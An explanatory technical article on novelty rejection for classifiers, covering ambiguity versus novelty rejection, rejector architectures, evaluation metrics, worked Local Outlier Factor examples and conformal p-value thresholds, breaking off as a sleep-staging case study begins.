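# Anomaly detectors as novelty rejectors: screening unfamiliar inputs before a classifier acts

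## Classifiers that can decline to answer

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or a loan application "will repay" or "will default". It learns from labelled examples, and its accuracy on later inputs depends on how closely they resemble those examples. A *novelty rejector* is a separate component that scores how far each new input departs from the training data. When the score is too high, the system withholds the classifier's answer, usually so that a person can look at the case. Most novelty rejectors are anomaly detectors, which are algorithms for finding unusual records in data.

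A classifier needs such a component because it is a function $h$ from possible inputs $\mathcal{X}$ to classes $\mathcal{Y}$, and a function has a value everywhere on its domain. A model that separates two classes with a straight line puts every point of the plane on one side or the other, even points far from any training example. Training doesn't correct this, because it selects an $h$ with a small average error on the training examples, and a region with no examples contributes nothing to that average. The output of $h$ in such a region is a by-product of the model's shape. A cat-or-dog classifier that receives a chest X-ray returns "cat" or "dog", sometimes with a high confidence score.

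The remedy is to add an output for declining to answer. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) split a model with a reject option into a predictor $h$, which produces an answer, and a rejector $r$, which decides whether the user gets it.

$$m(x)=\begin{cases}\text{reject} & \text{if the rejector turns the prediction down}\\ h(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

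When a classifier rejects an input, it leaves the input's class undecided and passes it to a human expert, a different classifier or a further test, all of which use additional resources. The reject option therefore makes sense only where rejecting an input is worse than classifying it correctly but better than misclassifying it.

### Two reasons to reject

Suppose a machine takes two measurements of every item, so each item is a point in the plane. The training items form two round clouds of equal size, with class A centred on (0, 0) and class B on (4, 0). Each cloud follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. The best classifier is the vertical line halfway between the clouds, where the first measurement equals 2.

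An item at (2, 0) lies on that line, and the probability of each class is exactly 50%. The item is not unusual, since the density of training items at that spot is about 0.022, roughly a quarter of the density at the centre of a cloud. But both classes produce items like it, so collecting more training data would not resolve the ambiguity. Declining to classify such an item is called *ambiguity rejection*.

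An item at (10, 0) lies six standard deviations beyond the centre of class B. The formula for the class probabilities gives B a probability within about one part in a hundred trillion of 1. Yet the density of training items there is about 66 million times lower than at the centre of B. No item has been seen there, and the near-certainty about B comes entirely from extending the two bell curves far past the data. Withholding the answer in such a case is called *novelty rejection*.

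Bayes' rule shows why the two decisions need different quantities. The probability of class $k$ given the input is

$$P(Y=k\mid X=x)=\frac{p(x\mid Y=k)\,P(Y=k)}{p(x)}.$$

Ambiguity rejection needs $P(Y\mid X)$, because ambiguity depends on how that probability is divided among the classes. But calculating it involves dividing by $p(x)$, which removes the number that would show that the item at (10, 0) is rare. Novelty rejection therefore needs $P(X)$, the distribution of the inputs by themselves. $P(X)$ adds the classes together, so it can't show whether they overlap at (2, 0). *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) draws the same contrast for a classifier with a straight boundary, where the ambiguity region is a band along the line and the novelty region is everything far from the training points.

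Hendrickx and colleagues formalize the distinction using the standard decomposition of expected squared error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the spread of the true answer at a given input. Bias is the gap between the true average answer and the average prediction of models of the chosen type. Variance is how much the prediction at that input would change if the model were trained on a different training set. Ambiguity rejection is appropriate when noise or bias is high, and novelty rejection when variance is high, because where examples are scarce the prediction depends heavily on which few examples, if any, happened to be in the training set. They say this happens when the data collection missed part of the population, when one class is so small that the model has low accuracy on it in exchange for higher overall accuracy, or when something new appears after training, including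 inputs that an adversary designed to mislead.

They call the two scenarios mutually exclusive, which seems too strong. An item at (2, 8) in the example above lies on the boundary and is also eight standard deviations from either cloud, so it fits both scenarios.

### From Chow's rule to distance rejection

Ambiguity rejection is the older idea. C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections set out the rule that most later work builds on. The system answers only if the largest class probability exceeds $1-t$, where the user chooses $t$ (Le Capitaine and Frélicot, 2012, *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*). If the class probabilities are correct, no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate. With $t = 0.3$, the example above gets a narrow rejection band, from about 1.8 to 2.2 on the first measurement. The item at (10,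 0) is far outside this band, so the system still classifies it.

Bernard Dubuisson and Mylène Masson dealt with such items in a 1993 paper on decision rules for problems with some classes unknown in advance. Le Capitaine and Frélicot credit them as the first to reject items whose overall density $p(x)$, summed over the known classes, falls below a threshold. Dubuisson and Masson called this *distance rejection* and distinguished it from Chow's ambiguity rejection. In the example, a density threshold of 0.001 rejects everything more than about three standard deviations from the nearest cloud centre, including about 1% of the ordinary items.

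An early application used both rules and met a limitation that remains today. Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier (1999), in *On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition*, wanted a car to detect when its catalytic converter had aged past the legal emission limit. Ageing a converter on an engine test bench is expensive, so they had training data from only two converters, one fresh and one aged exactly to the limit. They accepted a classification only when the class probability was above 0.7 and the density was above 0.02. But a half-worn converter, which is still legal, and a ruined one, which is not, both fall in regions without training data, so distance rejection alone cannot distinguish them. Boatas and colleagues therefore marked out two regions by hand, one for "unknown good" converters and one for converters worse than the limit. This works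 when an engineer can predict where the unfamiliar cases will appear. They note that drawing such regions becomes difficult with many measurements, and they had not yet measured the false-alarm rate.

More recent work makes both kinds of rejection with a single calculation. Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one. It tries each label on the new input, computes what share of the examples are at least as strange as the input would be with that label, and keeps the label if the share exceeds a chosen level. With two classes, the set can contain one label, both or neither. In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) have the classifier answer only when the set contains exactly one label. They treat a set with both labels as an ambiguity rejection and an empty set as a novelty rejection, and they prove what the error rate of the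 remaining answers will be. The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it assumes that new and old examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. A batch of inputs from a different source breaks that assumption, so the guarantee does not hold in the very situation a novelty rejector is meant for. The meaning of an empty set also depends on how strangeness is measured. If the measure comes from the classifier's own errors, an empty set indicates low confidence in every label, which does not necessarily mean that the input is far from the training data.

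### Where the rejector sits

Hendrickx and colleagues sort rejectors into three architectures by how data flow through them. A *separated* rejector screens each input first and passes only those it accepts to the predictor. With a *dependent* rejector, the predictor processes every input, and the rejector then decides using the predictor's output or internal state, such as the largest class probability in Chow's rule. An *integrated* rejector is a single model that both predicts and rejects, with "reject" as an additional class.

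Novelty rejection mostly uses the separated form. The rejector computes an anomaly score $s(x)$ from the input alone and compares it with a threshold $\tau$:

$$m(x)=\begin{cases}\text{reject} & \text{if } s(x)>\tau\\ h(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

(The survey reverses the inequality because its $r(x)$ is high for typical inputs.) The score may come from an estimate of the density $p(x)$, from a boundary that encloses the training data, or from a comparison with nearby training points, as in the Local Outlier Factor.

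Such a filter works with any predictor because it uses nothing from the predictor. An engineer can add it to an existing system without retraining anything, provided the original training inputs are still available to define what counts as familiar. It also saves computation, which matters if the predictor is a large model, because the predictor never runs on rejected inputs. Hendrickx and colleagues add that the filter is generally simpler to put into operation than a rejector that interacts with the predictor.

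The drawback is that the rejector's score for an input does not depend on which predictor is used or whether that predictor gets the input right. In the two-cloud example, the rejector accepts the item at (2, 0), where the predictor can do no better than a coin toss. It also rejects an item at (-4, 0), which is far from the data but on the side away from class B, so "A" may well be the right answer. Hendrickx and colleagues conclude that keeping the two parts separate often makes rejection sub-optimal. The separated design in effect uses unfamiliarity as a proxy for error, and how well it predicts error has to be measured case by case.

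Dependent rejectors can perform both types of rejection and can use the predictor's record of errors, but they are only as good as their confidence measure. For example, a rejector that uses the largest class probability accepts the item at (10, 0), while one that uses the density of the best-fitting class, $\max_k p(x\mid Y=k)$, rejects it. Training an integrated rejector adjusts prediction and rejection to each other, which can improve both. But it usually requires a specialized learning algorithm, and any change to the rejection rule requires retraining the whole model.

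### Anomalies, outliers, novelties and out-of-distribution inputs

The literature on the detectors used as novelty rejectors has a confused vocabulary. *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023) finds "rogue values", "mavericks" and "dirty data" used alongside more common terms. *Research and application of Transformer based anomaly detection model* (2024), a literature review, reports that researchers disagree on whether a novelty is an anomaly.

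For building a rejector, the most important distinction is whether the detector's training data are assumed to be clean. *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, part of the user guide for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, defines the two cases. In *outlier detection*, the dataset itself contains odd points, and the task is to find them while fitting the bulk of the data. In *novelty detection*, the training data count as clean, and the task is to judge new points against them. The guide explains that novelties can form a dense cluster but outliers cannot, because the available methods look for outliers in regions of low density. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanner and five hundred scans arrive that look alike and unlike anything before. A method that searches the pooled data for isolated points may well treat the new scans as a normal group, while a method that compares each scan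 with the old training set can flag all five hundred. In practice the distinction is less sharp, since few training sets are entirely clean. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives the example of physical measurements, where noise is unavoidable.

Another set of definitions classifies unusual inputs by where they come from. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) illustrates it with cats as the normal case. A dog is an *anomaly* because it comes from a different distribution. A LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an *outlier* because it is improbable but comes from the same distribution. A newly developed breed is a *novelty* because the distribution of cats has changed. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) makes the same distinctions with horses and adds *out-of-distribution*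 (OOD) inputs, which it defines as those belonging to none of the training classes. Many authors use OOD more broadly, for any input not drawn from the training distribution.

These words usually apply to the same inputs, but in two cases they apply to different ones. For example, a classifier that names a cat's breed from a photograph might have a handful of LaPerms among its training pictures.

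- A new picture of a LaPerm is rare but legitimate. It is in-distribution, and the classifier has a correct answer available. An anomaly detector may still give it a high score, since few training pictures resemble it. Whether rejecting it is a mistake depends on the purpose. In a test of OOD detection it counts as a false alarm, but for a system that wants to avoid errors it may be the right call, because a model with a handful of examples of a breed is likely to get that breed wrong.
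- A picture of a breed missing from the training set has no correct answer among the classes. But it has the fur, ears and whiskers of every other picture, so it may sit in the middle of the training data and get a low score. This is *near-OOD*, as opposed to *far-OOD* inputs such as a photograph of a road sign.

Unfamiliar inputs are generally harder to reject when they resemble the training data. *Metric Learning for Novelty and Anomaly Detection* (2018) compared how a network trained on some handwritten digits responded to digits it had not learned, photographs of house numbers and everyday objects, and random noise. The standard network correctly had low confidence on the house numbers, but its misplaced confidence was clearest on the unlearned digits, which were the inputs most like its training data. Resemblance also depends on the representation used to measure it. *A Unified Survey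 on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* points out that an image can differ little in its raw pixels but a great deal in the features a neural network has learned, so the choice of features partly determines what a rejector can detect.

Sometimes an input should be compared with only part of the training set. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) distinguishes novelty in the overall pattern from *conditional* novelty, where one variable is unusual given the others. For example, a payment can be common in general but highly unusual for a particular group of customers.

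One version of the survey by Hendrickx and colleagues treats novelty detection as a subfield of anomaly detection. The July 2023 revision reverses this, placing anomalies "under the category of novelties" because they are rare and differ from the training data. The difference matters little because the methods are essentially the same under any of the names, as *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* notes. An anomaly detector becomes a novelty rejector when it treats the predictor's training set as normal and a high anomaly score on a new input stops the predictor from answering.

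### Measuring a classifier that rejects

A model with a reject option succeeds when it gives a correct answer or withholds a wrong one, and fails when it gives a wrong answer or withholds a correct one. Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 test inputs right, and a rejector then withholds 200 of its answers, 120 of them wrong and 80 right.

*Coverage* is the share of inputs that get an answer. Here it is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Of the 800 answers, 720 are correct, so accuracy on the accepted inputs has risen from 80% to 90%. Neither number means much alone, because a system can raise its accuracy by answering only the easiest inputs and can reach full coverage by never rejecting any.

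The *accuracy-reject curve* shows the trade-off by plotting accuracy on the accepted inputs against the share rejected, as the threshold varies. This classifier's curve rises from 80% accuracy with no rejections to 90% with a fifth of the inputs rejected. Rejecting inputs at random would leave accuracy at 80%, while a perfect rejector would raise it to 100% by rejecting only the 200 errors. The curve depends heavily on the test set, and if all the test inputs come from the same source as the training data, it is almost no guide to how the system will handle novel inputs.

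Rejection is worthwhile only if it reduces the total loss. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of 0.3, the classifier's total loss without the rejector is 200. With the rejector, the loss is 80 from the remaining errors plus 60 from the rejections, or 140 in total. The classifier would have answered 120 of the 200 rejected inputs wrongly, so the break-even loss per rejection is 0.6. If a human review is more than 0.6 times as bad as an error, the hospital or bank would do better to let the classifier answer everything.

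Two further measures leave out the predictor and assess only how well the anomaly score separates OOD inputs from ordinary ones. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ordinary one. If four ordinary inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 4 and two OOD inputs score 2.5 and 5, the OOD input scores higher in six of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

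AUROC averages over all thresholds, whereas a working system uses only one. The *false-positive rate at 95% detection* is the share of ordinary inputs that the rejector turns away when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. If it turns away 300 of 1,000 ordinary inputs while catching 95 of 100 OOD ones, the rate is 30%. Many papers instead count ordinary inputs as the "positive" group, set the threshold to accept 95% of them, and report the share of OOD inputs that are also accepted, so the two figures are not comparable.

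Engineers rarely have labelled OOD inputs for setting the threshold in deployment, so they more often fix the coverage they want and read the threshold off held-out data. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure for rejectors based on confidence. To accept 95% of ordinary inputs using an anomaly score, they place the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores on ordinary data kept out of training. The rejected 5% may not be a random sample. Lenders and colleagues cite earlier findings that abstaining can raise overall accuracy while leaving some demographic groups worse off, and a rejector that penalises rarity seems especially likely to withhold answers from people underrepresented in the training data.

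How common novel inputs are also matters, and neither AUROC nor the false-positive rate reflects this. If the rejector with the 30% false-positive rate screens 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD, it catches 95 of those but also withholds 2,970 ordinary inputs. About 3% of the inputs sent to the human reviewer are therefore novel.

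## How the Local Outlier Factor scores an unfamiliar input

The simplest anomaly score for an input is its distance from the training data. A rejector finds the $k$ training points nearest to the input $x$, a set written $N_k(x)$, and averages their distances:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(x)} d(x,o)$$

This score works badly when some regions of the training data are denser than others. Suppose the training data are ten values of a single measurement, with five in a tight group at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and five in a loose group at 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18. An input of 1.0 lies outside the tight group, and its distance from the nearest member is six times the gap between members. An input of 15 lies in the middle of the loose group. Yet with $k=2$ the average distance is 0.65 for the input at 1.0 and 1 for the input at 15, so the score ranks 15 as more unusual. Changing the threshold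 doesn't help, because any threshold that accepts 15 also accepts 1.0.

In *LOF* (2000), Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues described the same problem with 502 points in the plane: a sparse cluster of 400, a dense cluster of 100 and two outliers. One outlier is closer to the dense cluster than the points of the sparse cluster are to one another. They showed that no distance cut-off flags this outlier without also flagging points of the sparse cluster. Their solution, the Local Outlier Factor (LOF), compares the density of training points around an input with the density around its neighbours.

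### From distances to a ratio of densities

The calculation starts with the *k-distance* of each training point $o$, which is the distance from $o$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other training points. With $k=2$, the k-distance is 0.1 for the three inner points of the tight group and 0.2 for the two at the ends. In the loose group, the corresponding distances are 2 and 4.

The *reachability distance* from an input $x$ to a training point $o$ is the actual distance, except that it can't be smaller than the k-distance of $o$:

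$$\text{reach-dist}_k(x,o)=\max\{k\text{-distance}(o),\ d(x,o)\}$$

Breunig and colleagues added this floor because distances between very close points fluctuate a lot by chance, and a larger $k$ smooths them more.

The *local reachability density* of $x$ is the inverse of its average reachability distance to its $k$ nearest training points:

$$\text{lrd}_k(x)=\left(\frac{1}{|N_k(x)|}\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\text{reach-dist}_k(x,o)\right)^{-1}$$

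LOF is then the average density of the neighbours divided by the density of $x$ itself:

$$\text{LOF}_k(x)=\frac{1}{|N_k(x)|}\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\frac{\text{lrd}_k(o)}{\text{lrd}_k(x)}$$

For the input at 1.0, the two nearest training points are 0.4 and 0.3, at distances of 0.6 and 0.7. Both distances exceed the floors, so the average reachability distance is 0.65 and the density is 1/0.65, or about 1.54. The training points 0.4 and 0.3 each have an average reachability distance of 0.15 to their own neighbours, so each has a density of 6.67. The LOF is 6.67/1.54, or about 4.3.

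| Input | Nearest training points | Average distance | Density of the input | Average density of its neighbours | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.4 and 0.3 | 0.65 | 1.54 | 6.67 | 4.3 |
| 15 | 14 and 16 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 18 and 16 | 83 | 0.012 | 0.33 | 28 |

LOF therefore reverses the ranking of 1.0 and 15. The floor affects only the input at 15, raising both distances from 1 to 2. Without any floors in the calculation, that input's LOF would be 0.5.

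A LOF of 3 means roughly that the density at the input is a third of the average density around it, according to *Goodness of Fit for Bayesian Generative Models with Applications in Population Genetics* (2025). Breunig and colleagues proved that LOF is close to 1 for points deep inside a cluster of fairly even density. They also proved lower and upper bounds for any point. The lower bound is the smallest reachability distance from the point to its neighbours, divided by the largest reachability distance from those neighbours to their own neighbours. The upper bound is the largest distance from the first group divided by the smallest from the second. For the input at 1.0, the bounds are 0.6/0.2 = 3 and 0.7/0.1 = 7.

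Because LOF is a ratio, the units cancel. The loose group is a copy of the tight group enlarged twenty times, so an input at 30, which is 12 beyond the loose group's edge, also gets 4.3. Between the groups, however, the LOF depends heavily on which group an input's neighbours belong to. An input at 5 has both its neighbours in the tight group and gets a LOF of 31, higher than the input at 100. At 6.1 one neighbour belongs to each group and the LOF is 17. At 6.3 both neighbours belong to the loose group, and the LOF drops to 1.6. A larger $k$ breaks this drop into smaller steps, since each change of neighbour then affects a smaller part of the average, but a higher LOF still doesn't always mean that an input is farther from everything in the training data.

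Nearest-neighbour distance alone is sometimes a better score than LOF. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms* reports an earlier comparison in which it was among the best methods for anomalies far from all the data, while LOF did best on local anomalies. LOF can also fail when the training data contains duplicates. If a training point has $k$ exact copies, its average reachability distance can be zero and its density infinite, and any input next to it then gets an infinite LOF score. Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only neighbours at distinct positions.

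### Scoring new inputs against a frozen training set

Breunig and colleagues designed LOF to find outliers within a database, where every point they score is also a possible neighbour of the others. A novelty rejector has to score inputs that arrive later. *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis* (Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, 2021) describes how to use LOF for this. The rejector calculates the density of every training point once, using only other training points as neighbours, and stores it. For a new input, it finds the nearest training points, calculates the input's density, and divides the average stored density of those points by the input's density.

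This matters when novel inputs arrive in groups, like the scans from a hospital's new scanner. Suppose inputs of 100, 101 and 102 arrive together. Each gets an LOF of about 28 against the frozen training set. If an engineer adds them to the training data and runs ordinary outlier detection with $k=2$, they become one another's neighbours and get scores of 0.88, 1.33 and 0.88, which look normal. If three such records get into the training set by mistake, the rejector will likewise accept further inputs around 101.

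scikit-learn has a separate novelty mode for this purpose. Its *LocalOutlierFactor* page warns against using that mode to score the training data, because a training point presented as a new input counts as its own nearest neighbour. Suppose the training set contains a stray at 100. Ordinary outlier detection gives it a LOF of about 28. In novelty mode, its two neighbours are itself, at distance zero, and the point at 18. Its own low density is now one of the two densities averaged in the numerator, so its LOF falls to about 14. An engineer who sets the threshold from such scores is likely to set it too low, and the system will then reject more ordinary inputs than planned. scikit-learn stores the correct training scores when it fits the model.

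### Choosing the neighbours and the features

LOF can change greatly with $k$. The tight group has only five points, so with $k=5$, each one's fifth neighbour is the training point at 10. The k-distances in the group jump from 0.1 or 0.2 to between 9.6 and 10. These floors replace the much smaller real distances, and the LOF of the input at 1.0 drops from 4.3 to exactly 1.

A cluster therefore needs more than $k$ points before any point can count as an outlier relative to it. Breunig and colleagues show this with clusters of 10, 35 and 500 points. The points in the smallest cluster are strong outliers for $k$ between 10 and 35. From $k=36$, the neighbourhoods of points in the 35-point cluster begin to include points from the smallest one. From $k=45$, the neighbourhoods of points in both clusters include points from the largest, so the 35 points become outliers too. For a rejector, $k$ is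 roughly the number of similar training examples needed to make a kind of input familiar. With $k=20$ and six training pictures of a rare cat breed, a new picture of that breed has at least fourteen neighbours from other breeds and may well get a high score.

Very small values of $k$ are also unreliable. Breunig and colleagues found that below about 10, even evenly spread data can contain points with a LOF well above 1. They recommend calculating LOF over a range of $k$, usually starting between 10 and 20, and taking the maximum. Many users keep scikit-learn's default of 20. *Comparison of Outlier Detection Algorithms on String Data* (2026) lists other rules in use, such as $5\log n$ or 3% of the $n$ training points. It cites researchers who consider these rules poorly justified and instead choose $k$ so that each point's score is similar to its neighbours' scores.

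The usual way to tune a setting such as $k$ is cross-validation, which tries several values and keeps the one with the fewest errors on held-out data. But this requires examples of the anomalies the detector should catch, and *Automatic Hyperparameter Tuning Method for Local Outlier Factor* (2019) points out that their kind and proportion can differ greatly between training and use. The choice of $k$ may matter less with plenty of data. Szyc and colleagues found that it had a negligible effect with their large image datasets.

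The scale of the features also affects the score. If one feature is income in euros and another is age in years, two people who differ by €1,000 and 50 years are about 1,001 apart, and age contributes almost nothing. *Enhancing Claim Classification with Feature Extraction from Anomaly-Detection-Derived Routine and Peculiarity Profiles* (2022) describes the typical practice as scaling the features, then using straight-line distance. For a novelty rejector, the scaling factors have to come from the training set and stay fixed, or the same input would get different scores on different days. Scaling also gives an irrelevant feature as much weight as an important one, so someone still has to decide which features to include.

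With many features, LOF can miss a large departure on just one of them. If all features are independent with a standard deviation of 1, two ordinary points with two features are typically about 2 apart. An input six standard deviations off on one feature is about 6.3 from a typical training point, which is easy to detect. With 1,000 features, the two distances are 44.7 and 45.1, a difference of 1%, so the LOF score barely changes.

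LOF works better when a novel input differs from the training data across many features. Szyc and colleagues simulated two known classes, with 1,000 training points each, and a novel group shifted slightly on every feature. They compared LOF with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from a class centre relative to the estimated spread of that class. At 1,000 features, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 50%, no better than chance, while LOF stayed above 80%. The Mahalanobis distance requires an estimate of how every pair of features varies together. With 1,000 features, that means estimating about 500,000 numbers from 1,000 points per class, whereas LOF needs only the distances between points. For images, those distances are usually computed from neural network features instead of raw pixels.

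LOF must keep the whole training set because any training point could be a nearest neighbour of the next input. A million examples with 2,048 features each take about 8 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and comparing a new input with all of them takes about two billion subtractions. Fitting is slower still, because the time to calculate all pairwise distances between training points grows with the square of their number, as *A Meta-level Analysis of Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022) notes. A search index can avoid most of these comparisons when there are few features. In Breunig and colleagues' timings, running time with an index grew almost linearly with the number of points for 2 and 5 features, but the index lost much of its advantage at 10 and 20.

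### Turning the score into a decision

By default, scikit-learn treats a LOF above 1.5 as abnormal, but this threshold does not correspond to a fixed rate of false alarms. Breunig and colleagues computed the LOF of 375 German football players from their games played, goals per game and position, and only five exceeded 1.5. The league's top scorer had the highest LOF, 1.87. In a set of ice-hockey statistics, with the same range of $k$, the highest LOF was 6.0. A threshold of 2 would flag several of the hockey players but none of the football players.

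Alternatively, scikit-learn lets the user set a *contamination* rate, the share of the training data to treat as abnormal. Its example *Novelty detection with Local Outlier Factor (LOF)* trains on 200 normal points with a rate of 10%. The threshold therefore classes about 20 of them as abnormal, and the rejector is likely to reject a similar share of ordinary new inputs.

A better method is to take a percentile of the scores on held-out ordinary inputs, known as *calibration* inputs. The conformal p-value makes the resulting share of false alarms exact for a finite sample. If $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the calibration inputs and $s$ is the anomaly score, here LOF, then

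$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s(z_i)\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

Suppose a new input has a LOF of 2.1, and three of 99 calibration inputs score at least that high. Then $p=4/100=0.04$, and a system that rejects at $p\le 0.05$ withholds the answer.

The guarantee again assumes that the new input and the calibration inputs are exchangeable. An ordinary new input is then equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 scores, so it ranks in the top five at most 5% of the time. This is true for any anomaly score, but not if the calibration inputs were also training points, because LOF scores stored points differently from new ones.

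Keeping calibration data separate leaves fewer points for training. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) tests a method that avoids this split. Its simulations use only 150 reference points, of which the competing methods set aside 25%, 50% or 75% for training. Resampling is another option, but Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) warn in *Beyond Validity* that it does not automatically preserve the guarantee.

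### What the p-value does and does not guarantee

The guarantee covers only false alarms. The rule $p\le 0.05$ might catch nearly every novel input or almost none, depending on how well the score separates novel inputs from ordinary ones. Nor does a p-value of 0.04 mean there is a 4% chance that the input is ordinary.

According to *On min-Storey estimators for multiple testing and conformal novelty detection* (2026), the scores of the calibration inputs and the *ordinary* new inputs must be exchangeable, given the scores of the novel ones. The novel inputs don't have to be exchangeable with anything, so the method remains valid when they arrive, but a change in the ordinary inputs invalidates it. If a hospital calibrates its rejector in summer and its usual patients are sicker in winter, the rejector may turn away far more than 5% of them.

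When such a change is well understood, weights can correct for it. Each calibration score counts in proportion to how much more common inputs of that kind have become since the engineer collected the calibration data. Hennhöfer and Preisach describe two limits. Weights can't account for a kind of ordinary input that the calibration data could never have contained. They also make small p-values harder to reach for inputs that have become much more common. With 999 equally weighted calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. For an input with 20 times their average weight, it is 20/(20 + 999), or about 0.02, so the system can't reject that input at the 1% level however high its LOF. The engineer can also calibrate on whole groups kept out of training, such as all the listings of some sellers.

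Even without any change, the 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) stress that an organization has only one calibration set and might have been unlucky with it. If the calibration inputs are independent and no scores tie, the long-run share of ordinary inputs rejected follows a known distribution. For nine calibration sets in ten, this share lies between about 2% and 9% with 99 inputs, and between about 4% and 6% with 999. The paper also gives adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but the adjustment makes novel inputs harder to detect.

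The 5% is also an average over all kinds of ordinary input, so a rejector could turn away 1% of a common kind and 30% of a rare one. *Localized* p-values address this by giving more weight to calibration inputs that resemble the new one. For bicycle rentals, which peak at around 8:00 and 18:00, a new count would be compared mainly with counts from a similar time of day. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* notes that this weighting leaves fewer effective calibration points, and that with little data a localized p-value may perform worse than an ordinary one. Its method also uses the incoming inputs to estimate what is normal at each time of day, but gives less weight to those that look different from the calibration data.

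### When novel inputs are rare

A false-alarm rate far below the 30% of the earlier example helps, but most rejected inputs can still be ordinary. Suppose again that 1% of 10,000 inputs are novel, and that the rejector catches 90% of these and rejects 5% of the ordinary ones. It then rejects 90 of the 100 novel inputs and 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so only about 15% of the 585 rejected inputs are novel.

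The same detector looks very different if novel inputs are more or less common:

| Novel share of 10,000 inputs | Novel inputs rejected | Ordinary inputs rejected | Novel share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

In the middle case, the classifier answers 9,415 inputs, of which only 10 are novel. The rejector has reduced the share of the classifier's inputs that are novel from 1% to about 0.1%. Whether this justifies 495 unnecessary reviews depends on the cost of a review and on how many of the novel inputs the classifier would have got wrong. For at least half of the rejected inputs to be novel at the same detection rate, the rejector could turn away at most 90 ordinary inputs, or 0.9% of them.

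If inputs can be judged in batches, the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* directly controls the share of false alarms among the rejections. It finds the largest $j$ for which the $j$-th smallest of the batch's $m$ p-values is at most $\alpha j/m$, then rejects the $j$ inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that with conformal p-values the expected share of ordinary inputs among the rejections is at most $\alpha$, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. This guarantee is also an average, and *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) points out that it doesn't bound the share in any one batch.

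Detecting rare novelties requires very small p-values, and the smallest possible p-value with $n$ calibration inputs is $1/(n+1)$. To reject 100 inputs out of 10,000 with $\alpha=0.10$, the procedure needs p-values of 0.001 or less, which requires at least 999 calibration inputs. Hennhöfer and Preisach give an example with 1,000 calibration inputs, a batch of 1,000 and the same $\alpha$. With a perfect score, the procedure detects all the novel inputs if the batch contains ten, but only 3% of them on average if it contains five, because five p-values at the minimum aren't enough to trigger any rejection. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) also finds that calibration set size is a much tighter constraint when novelties are rare.

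An engineer can't judge from AUROC whether a score will work when novel inputs are rare. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated two scores with an AUROC of 90% each, in batches where 5% of inputs were novel. The first caught about half of the novel inputs and the second caught 0.02%. The first gave some novel inputs extremely high scores, while the second placed most of them only moderately above the ordinary ones. An engineer choosing a detector for rare novelties therefore needs to know how many it catches at a false-alarm rate of 1% or 0.1%.

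Guarding against an unlucky calibration set can greatly reduce the share of novel inputs detected here. In another of their simulations, with 1,000 calibration inputs, the standard procedure detected 56% of novel inputs, but for 31% of calibration sets the expected share of false alarms exceeded the target. Adjusting the p-values to be valid for 90% of calibration sets nearly eliminated that problem but reduced detection to 0.1%. With 5,000 calibration inputs, the adjustment reduced detection much less, from 61% to 48%.

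Batch screening also makes the decision about one input depend on the others in the batch. Hennhöfer and Preisach kept a novel input and its p-value fixed and varied the rest of the batch. The chance of rejecting the input was 75% among 24 ordinary inputs and 45% among 249. Replacing nine of the 249 with other novel inputs raised the chance to 70%. A rejector that must decide before the classifier answers each request has no batch, so it has to use a fixed threshold, which leaves the share of false alarms dependent on the base rate.

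## Sleep recordings from patients unlike those in the training data

One unusual patient in a sleep laboratory can produce about a thousand novel inputs in a night. The laboratory records the patient's brain waves, eye movements, muscle tone, heart activity and breathing overnight. A technician or physician divides the recording into 30-second segments and labels each one as wakefulness (W), light sleep (N1), intermediate sleep (N2), deep sleep (N3) or rapid-eye-movement sleep (R). The resulting chart is the first step in diagnosing disorders such as sleep apnoea or insomnia. Scoring a full night by hand can take up to two hours, according to *Bridging AI and Clinical Practice* (Bechny, Monachino and colleagues, 2024).

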